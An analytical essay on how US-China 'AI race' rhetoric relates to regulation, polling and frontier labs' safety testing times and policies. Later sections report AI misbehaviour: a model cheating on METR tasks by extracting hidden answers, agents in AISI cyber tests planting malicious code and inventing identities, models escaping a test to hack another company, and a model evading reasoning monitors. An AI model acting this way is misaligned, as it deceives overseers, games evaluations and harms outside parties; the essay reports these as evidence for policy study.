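People who want a moonshot in AI usually compare it to the Manhattan Project rather than Apollo. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for spending a trillion dollars on computers and power to beat China, and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. That November, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended that the government race to AGI with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

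Some of the people who had talked most about the rivalry opposed the idea. In March 2025 Schmidt and Wang, writing with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warned that China might respond to such a project with sabotage. They concluded that the United States should be careful about how it competed.

President Trump ordered a more modest effort, the Genesis Mission, on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy would combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and show it working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The order used both race and moonshot framing, describing a race for technological dominance, comparing the effort with the Manhattan Project, and setting a deadline, as Kennedy did. But it concerned the government's own laboratories and did not relax any safety rule for AI companies. People have mostly used moonshot framing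 in AI to ask for money or machines, which a program can use for testing as well as for speed.

### Counting the language

Researchers have tried to measure how common race framing is by reading or searching large numbers of documents. Their main difficulty is deciding which statements count as race framing.

For its first study, CSET, the Georgetown center, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It defined the "competition" frame as any description of AI as a contest, whether an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. It also coded whether writers used the frame to explain the world, urge a change or criticize the frame itself. The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. In the United States, the people most often linked to using the frame to urge change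 came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In a 2021 follow-up covering more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, CSET compared how often articles used the competition frame and three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020 competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many of those were ordinary financial reports. Both studies end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they don't cover the debate since then.

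*RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes software that does this coding automatically. Its rules can count factual reports as framing. A sentence reporting that China is outpacing other countries in a technology counts as a competition frame because "outpacing" implies a race, even if the sentence is accurate and doesn't call for any action. A high count could therefore mean that writers have become more excitable or that China has caught up.

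Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined who uses which metaphors in a 300,000-word sample from the European Union, Britain and the United States, much of it from committee hearings. Company speakers used race metaphors most consistently, while academics and campaigners mixed many metaphors. Stone thinks companies do this deliberately, though a shared business outlook could also explain it. He also argues that when campaigners describe AI as a war without naming an enemy, the public thinks of a foreign state, and a national champion then seems like the answer. If he is right, warnings about AI could make losing the race seem worse, the opposite of what the two-developer model predicts for warnings of catastrophe.

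*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme that witnesses and senators shared. One chief executive cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. So lobbyists have described China both as a rival that will win because its companies face fewer restraints and as an example of too much regulation.

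*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025, covering the whole rivalry rather than just AI. American language turned lastingly hostile in March 2018, and Chinese language in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a later hardening of China's position, whereas China's own nationalist language did not. This supports the worry that race talk can be self-fulfilling. However, Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018, and in May 2019 he raised tariffs and restricted the Chinese company Huawei. Beijing may have been responding to those measures rather than to the statements that accompanied them.

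### The case that race talk weakens rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks this idea depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer even if its AI is less safe.

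Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Against the second, he points to environmental rules, which he says encouraged carmakers such as Tesla and BYD, and to companies that say clear rules help them work. Against the third, he argues that deregulation makes it easier for criminals and hostile states to misuse the same models.

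The first argument is the strongest, but its force depends on how much a short lead matters. A few months' lead in chatbots hardly matters if rivals then copy the product, but even a temporary lead could matter a great deal if it allowed a country to break another's military codes or use AI to build much better AI. The second argument is harder to judge because the evidence comes mostly from other industries. If Abiri is right that good rules slow companies only a little, companies could accept them and still race.

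Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have used the supposed arms race to set their own limits on acceptable risk in military AI, when elected officials and regulators should set them. Chauncey Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave others to decide which to accept.

Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the story is wrong about China, which is why he calls a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". An article in Transformer cites Chinese policy documents that support him. The government's "AI+" plan, its main national strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government had not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the article's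 author wrote a paper on this subject together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing a different approach, although some Chinese companies talk about AGI too.

A government can keep its ambitions out of its published plans, but it would have more trouble hiding a national program on the scale that Aschenbrenner proposed. Plans can also change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

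### The reply

Defenders of race framing can accept much of this and still say that the rivalry is real. China wants to lead in AI, its companies build models close to the best American ones, and both countries' armed forces use the technology. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that officials rightly worry about losing, because AI will reshape weapons, medicine and the economy. Spreading AI through factories and armies is also a form of competition, and a country can fall dangerously behind a rival that wants only to use AI widely.

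Both sides cite the narrow gap between the US and China. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes Stanford researchers as concluding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". Abiri argues from the small gap that speed gains little, while officials argue from it that the country has no time to spare. In the models, believing that a rival is close makes a developer less careful, so even an accurate report of a narrow gap can raise risk.

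The race has led to new rules as well as the removal of old ones. Export controls cost American chipmakers sales, and Nvidia called them "misguided". Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, told a hearing in January 2026 that the Trump administration was "ceding our advantages" by allowing some chip sales to China, and he promoted a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Two months later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require certain chips to verify their location. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race".

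These rules target a rival, however, and do nothing to make an American company test a model. They may not even have held China back for long. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost of developing AI in China, but Chinese companies adapted with more efficient models and software. So the race argument evidently leads politicians to favor rules that appear to burden China, rather than to oppose every rule.

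### What Americans tell pollsters

Politicians who say that voters want to win the race can point to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported responses to a similar question that offered answers in words instead of numbers. Other polls asked about rules for AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes surveys by the polling firm Change Research, and *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Rachyl Jones, 2026) reports a poll for a group of artists' organizations that campaigns on AI and copyright.

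| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more, and 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is US leadership, in words? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
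| Rachyl Jones, March 2026 | Support for several AI goals | Guardrails were more popular than leading China |

The gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes mostly from which answers each organization counted, rather than from a drop in enthusiasm. RAND's figure includes anyone slightly above the middle of the scale, while Pew's includes only those who answered "very important." Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers gives 77%. A politician could truthfully say that about three-quarters of Americans consider the lead important, or that fewer than half consider it very important.

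Both questions also let people support leadership without giving anything up, and many people want both leadership and strict safety rules. In its March 2025 survey, Change Research found majorities for keeping the lead over China, slowing China's progress and setting stricter rules at home. When the firm made voters choose, most chose the rules in both 2025 and 2026. Even among Republicans, more favored regulation than opposed it.

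The forced choice has its own weaknesses. "Stricter rules" can mean anything from labeling fake videos to halting development, and each voter imagines a different version. The loss is also unclear, because the question mentioned only a possible loss of the country's lead. A voter who expects the country to fall a few months behind may answer differently from one who expects it to lose a war. Forcing people to choose also hides how many would rather have both stricter rules and the lead.

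None of these surveys isolates the effect of race language. A pollster could do that by asking two random groups to choose between strict rules and faster progress, and telling only the second group that slower progress would help China. If, hypothetically, 65% of the first group and 57% of the second chose the rules, the mention of China would have lowered support for them by eight points. GovAI's 2018 experiment came close to this, but everyone in it had already read about a race.

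A Stanford experiment that Stone describes suggests that such an effect is possible. About 500 people read the same crime statistics in articles that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Those who read about a beast were more likely to want police and prisons, and those who read about a virus were more likely to want social reforms. But people have heard about the race with China for years, so another mention may not change their minds. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried in January 2026 that the phrase had become "commonplace".

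Pew Research Center also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although most comparisons of the models put the American ones slightly ahead. Believing that their country was behind may have made some Americans want to cut safety rules, but evidently too few to end majority support for the rules.

### Which rules failed and which survived

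If race rhetoric weakens regulation, more safety rules should have failed as the rhetoric intensified. The record from 2022 to early 2026 is mixed.

| Measure | How people used the race | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip sales to China | To support them | In force from October 2022, with later changes |
| Biden's 2023 order on safety testing | To defend its repeal | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
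| California's SB 1047 | To oppose it | The legislature passed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | To support it | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | To oppose state rules in general | The governor signed it in September 2025 |

Supporters of SB 1047 blame its defeat on the industry's campaign, which included the warning about China. But legislators had heard that warning and passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Companies had also argued that the bill would drive them out of California, which could concern a governor regardless of China. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does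 not require them to pass a safety test before release.

The repeal of Biden's order is a better example of how people used the race to argue against regulation, though it doesn't show that the argument had an effect. The order had required leading developers to test their models for safety, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes its replacement as a shift toward competitiveness. Sacks said that DeepSeek's new model, R1, proved Trump right to repeal the order. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised six months earlier, so fear of R1 can't explain the decision.

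The failure of the proposed ban on state AI laws is the clearest evidence against a strong effect of race rhetoric. Its supporters said America would lose the AI race without it, and their party controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. The Senate still rejected it almost unanimously. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

Race talk may have done more to prevent new federal rules than to remove existing ones. The United States still had no binding federal AI law in early 2026, but Congress often fails to regulate technology. It had never passed a general privacy law, though lawmakers had been proposing one since long before anyone worried about an AI race. *Bounding the Black Box* records that China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, altered media and generative AI in 2022 and 2023. These rules mostly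 concern censorship and social control, and China's government doesn't need to persuade a legislature, so the comparison shows only that a country can compete in AI while regulating it.

Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, found that measures mentioning China made up a larger share of the bills in Congress in late 2025, but a bill can mention China to justify either regulating AI or leaving it alone. A better test would follow individual bills. Sponsors often remove the strictest clauses before a vote, and researchers could check whether the legislators who asked for those cuts had cited China.

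### The slowdown debate and the talks with China

In September 2026, after several leading AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump responded that the United States must keep its lead over China, as CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that Chinese state media meanwhile called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. The race therefore gave people in both the United States and China a reason to distrust the same proposal. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's models would predict when neither side trusts the other to stop.

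But Trump had other reasons to refuse. He thought the warnings were overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), and he had opposed AI regulation since his campaign. The race gave him a popular way to explain his refusal, but he might well have refused without it.

Trump's language about China did not prevent talks between the two governments. He and President Xi Jinping had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Less than two weeks after Trump dismissed the slowdown, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term missing from China's main AI plan.

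Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, days after Washington tightened its limits on technology for China. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes a warm meeting, after which China said that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Five months earlier, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Officials who talk about a race can evidently still negotiate about its dangers.

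The results are limited, however, and they fit Abiri's complaint that the rivalry reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump refused worldwide rules at the time of the summit. Keeping a human involved is a minor concession for both armies, because a commander can approve an AI's recommendation in a second. Promising to delay a stronger model until it passed certain tests would be a larger concession, and neither country has made that promise.

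### The bills before Congress

In September, Garekar judged major AI safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, but Trump could still veto any safety bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

In early 2026 lawmakers also cited the race in debates over bills unrelated to testing AI models. According to Roll Call, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, spoke of an "AI arms race with China" when his committee considered a bill on refineries for critical minerals, which chipmakers need. The bill would let the president waive some environmental requirements for the refineries, whereas the chip bills that Meeks and Mast supported would add some rules.

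The effect of race talk on votes will be easier to study than its effect on earlier decisions if the same legislators vote on both safety rules and chip export controls. Legislators who consistently want to beat China should support the export controls, while those who mainly dislike regulation would oppose both. If many members cite the race when opposing safety rules and then vote to sell China more chips, the race was probably not their reason.

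## Testing time and release decisions at AI companies

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to test a model before they release it. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, therefore decide mostly for themselves how long to test and how much risk to accept, much as Uber did in Arizona. Outsiders can check a few of these decisions because testers sometimes publish how many days they had with a model, and the companies publish limits on risk.

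### A launch party and a week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 after testing it under a new protocol for assessing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before they began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A representative of the team responsible also described the timing as "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI's spokesman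 said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which describes the model's risks and tests, reports that more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, worked from early March to late June 2024. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch. This account and the employees' complaints that the catastrophic-risk tests were rushed through in one week can both be true, because the red teamers were probing successive versions of the model for many kinds of fault.

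The employees' complaints about the date are good evidence of schedule pressure, but the leaders could have picked it to beat a rival, to suit a marketing plan, or both.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares six months for GPT-4 in 2023 with sometimes less than a week for newer models, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) connects the cut to a race in its headline. Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, in which OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

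OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A company that releases four similar models a year can reuse much of its testing, and it could hardly spend six months testing each one. But automated tests cover only dangers someone has already thought of, and outsiders can't tell how much of the old work the new tests replaced.

### Days of access

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects figures that companies and outside evaluators have published on how long models were tested before release. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong. Most of the testing periods listed are for evaluations by METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, is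 also included.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Over 100 red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch | Dates in the system card |
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | METR |
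| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (3 weeks by METR's account) | System card |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week | System card and a later study |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | System card |
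| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

The European Union's code of practice for general AI models recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks, or about 15 business days. It received the model four weeks before release, so it would have had 20 business days only if it had kept access until the release.

Outside testers get little time with the models, but that time has not shrunk steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025. Over the same months, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model and the White House declared that the country was in a race. If talk of a race were generally shortening outside tests, METR should have had less time. AISI's time with Anthropic's models did fall, from about a week to three working days. These few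 cases, which involve different testers, can't establish a trend in either direction.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of a short testing period limiting a model's evaluation. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received an early version on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it judged that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. With more time, Apollo might have given one. Anthropic released the model on February 5, and the published account doesn't explain why it chose that date.

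The table excludes the companies' own testing, which may last longer or start earlier than the outside testing. It also excludes every model for which nobody published a figure, and those models may have had the shortest testing windows. The figures don't include planned testing times, so readers can't tell whether a company cut a test short or always meant to finish it in a week.

More testing time would not always have helped. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and described its access without giving the number of days. It tried to estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating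 as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, which is beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behavior from the company's monitors, and that testing before release can't rule this out because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

Less testing can even be a precaution. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber tests, and 17 of those actions involved the previous Mythos model. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled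 the safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. It may have kept the new model from AISI for the same reason, to save time, or because of a disagreement. Ticong found no public explanation, so the lack of AISI testing is not evidence that Anthropic rushed the release.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's answer to the Financial Times linked safety and competition more explicitly than the story did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published on April 15, set two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

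OpenAI then added an exception, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that before or while adjusting them, it would confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

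The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If 1,000 people want to misuse such a model and 950 of them can already use a rival's unprotected one, blocking them on OpenAI's model stops at most 50. But if three companies have such a clause and one of them releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3 out of 10, the other two may lower theirs from 8 to 4 and still truthfully say they are more careful than the first. The least careful company would then set the level for all of them, which is the race to the bottom that critics fear, and this could happen without any race rhetoric.

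As written, the clause applies only if a rival has released something and OpenAI has confirmed the release. A senator's warning about China or a chief executive's talk of winning wouldn't meet that condition. Race talk could still make OpenAI's leaders too quick to decide that the condition had been met, but the promised public announcement would give outsiders a chance to check.

OpenAI also narrowed the framework in a way that had nothing to do with rivals, by moving mass persuasion out of it and into the company's other usage rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A company can loosen a safety policy for several reasons at once, so the date of a change is poor evidence of its cause.

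### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic explained that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It called this a "collective action problem" and argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set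 the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic gave the same reason elsewhere. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had found it very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

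Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea. He explained that under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, at great cost, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

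Karnofsky's account resembles the Shuttle program's, where managers with a launch schedule to meet estimated far lower risks than their engineers did. His account is unusually good evidence because he was inside the company and the admission is embarrassing to it, although it also supports the change he wanted. The pressure he described came from the rule's cost to the business. Removing that cost should make it easier for staff to report a high risk honestly, but it also makes it easier for the company to go ahead after they do.

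Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic started from strict measures that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from looser measures and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any protection already in place.

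Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to think that honesty about limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also appreciated the honesty but read the new policy as giving up hard barriers to release and leaving the company to decide whether its own arguments are good enough.

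### What the texts reveal about words

These are the most direct statements so far in which a company ties a safety rule to its competitors, and they point mainly to real competition. Anthropic wrote its first exception for reckless rivals in 2023, before the loudest political talk of an AI race, so that talk can't have created the concern. The reasons are also specific. Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this suspicion that a competitor will never stop can make restraint collapse.

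But Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, "has not yet arisen". It changed its rule because of what it expected rivals to do. Rhetoric could influence such expectations, since people who hear every day that a rival will never slow down may stop looking for signs that it might. However, Anthropic's leaders know much more about their competitors than newspaper readers do, and nobody has shown that speeches changed what they expected.

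Race talk may also have influenced Anthropic through federal policy. The company listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change and wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness. If politicians' talk about China helped prevent federal rules, and the lack of rules persuaded Anthropic that it couldn't rely on others to slow down, then the talk contributed to the change even if no one at Anthropic believed it. Both links are uncertain. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that fixing design flaws was his first concern.

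Financial pressure may also explain why companies are reluctant to pause. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, and that Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. A pause would be expensive for such a company even if it never used the word "race". Executives may prefer to cite competitors because that sounds more responsible than citing investors' objections.

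Anthropic's new policy also commits it to delay in two situations that depend on its rivals' progress. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic kept the appendix containing these promises in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The first promise is close to the leader's strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team uses its lead to work on safety. It may seldom apply, because it requires clear evidence of a lead and companies hide their best models from one another.

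In the same policy, Anthropic uses moonshot framing, but for safety. It plans "moonshot R&D for security", projects to look for unconventional ways to stop the best-funded attackers from stealing its models.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built Mythos, a model it considered too destabilizing for cybersecurity to release publicly. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the company gave a limited version to selected organizations for defensive work and later added 150 more. This suggests that being first to market was not its only concern.

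Anthropic restricted the model less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, so it was still willing to hold back a model without the written rule. The restriction also had commercial advantages. One ChinaFile contributor calls the model exceptionally expensive, and a company might ration such a model anyway. The announcement also advertised how powerful Anthropic's work had become. Still, Anthropic gave up sales and cited danger as the reason.

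By the end of April, OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, which weakened the case for withholding Mythos. The blog bayesiansapien (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on AISI's cyber tests and became the second model to complete a full simulated network attack on its own. Withholding a model protects much less once a comparable one is on sale, but the blog goes too far in concluding that withholding a model no longer made sense. Even a few weeks' delay gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools, and the two companies' safeguards may differ.

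Anthropic nevertheless kept restricting Mythos. By September it was selling Claude Fable 5.1, but only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Ticong describes the two as the same underlying model, with certain work blocked in Fable. A US government review had preceded the restrictions on the previous version, so they may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice. The Trump administration had meanwhile issued an order for voluntary government oversight in the 30 days before a release. If companies comply, that period would be longer than almost every window in the table.

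OpenAI also held back after an accident in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Experts told Fortune that these models might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own framework required it to pause development (Nolan, 2026). In August, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because hackers might use it to overwhelm defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches of its own on July 30, stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems.

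Astra came out on September 3, about a month after OpenAI announced the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI had encrypted copies of the model, paused any work that didn't meet the new safeguards, and required staff to complete a test of the model's behavior before using it internally. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could fix their security weaknesses, while OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic. OpenAI thus applied its stricter rules while under strong competition. A month is short compared with NASA's 20-month delay after the Apollo 1 fire, but nobody had died in OpenAI's case, and software is quicker to change than a space capsule.

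In the system card, OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, judging that it was better behaved overall and that additional monitoring would help. The company accepted a known risk, and its published reasons for doing so concern the model's behavior.

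The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up part of the gain but still released a model far more capable of hacking. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes similar moves at other Chinese companies. Tencent published an 81-page system card with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its model could escape human control.

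These steps started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Still, the steps undermine the argument that an American company can't be careful because Chinese companies never will be. Thorbecke thinks the change is partly due to pressure from Chinese officials, who dislike anything they can't control.

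### Calls to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees spoke publicly during the supposed race, although critics say that race talk silences cautious people. They addressed the government as well as their own bosses, which makes sense if they thought that no company would slow down alone. The letter doesn't document any dropped tests, and employees who were afraid to sign would not appear on it.

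In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed him, as did Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei gave more specific proposals. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the companies, let the government block dangerous training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Even 60 days would be nearly three times as long as the three weeks METR spent testing GPT-5, its longest test in the table.

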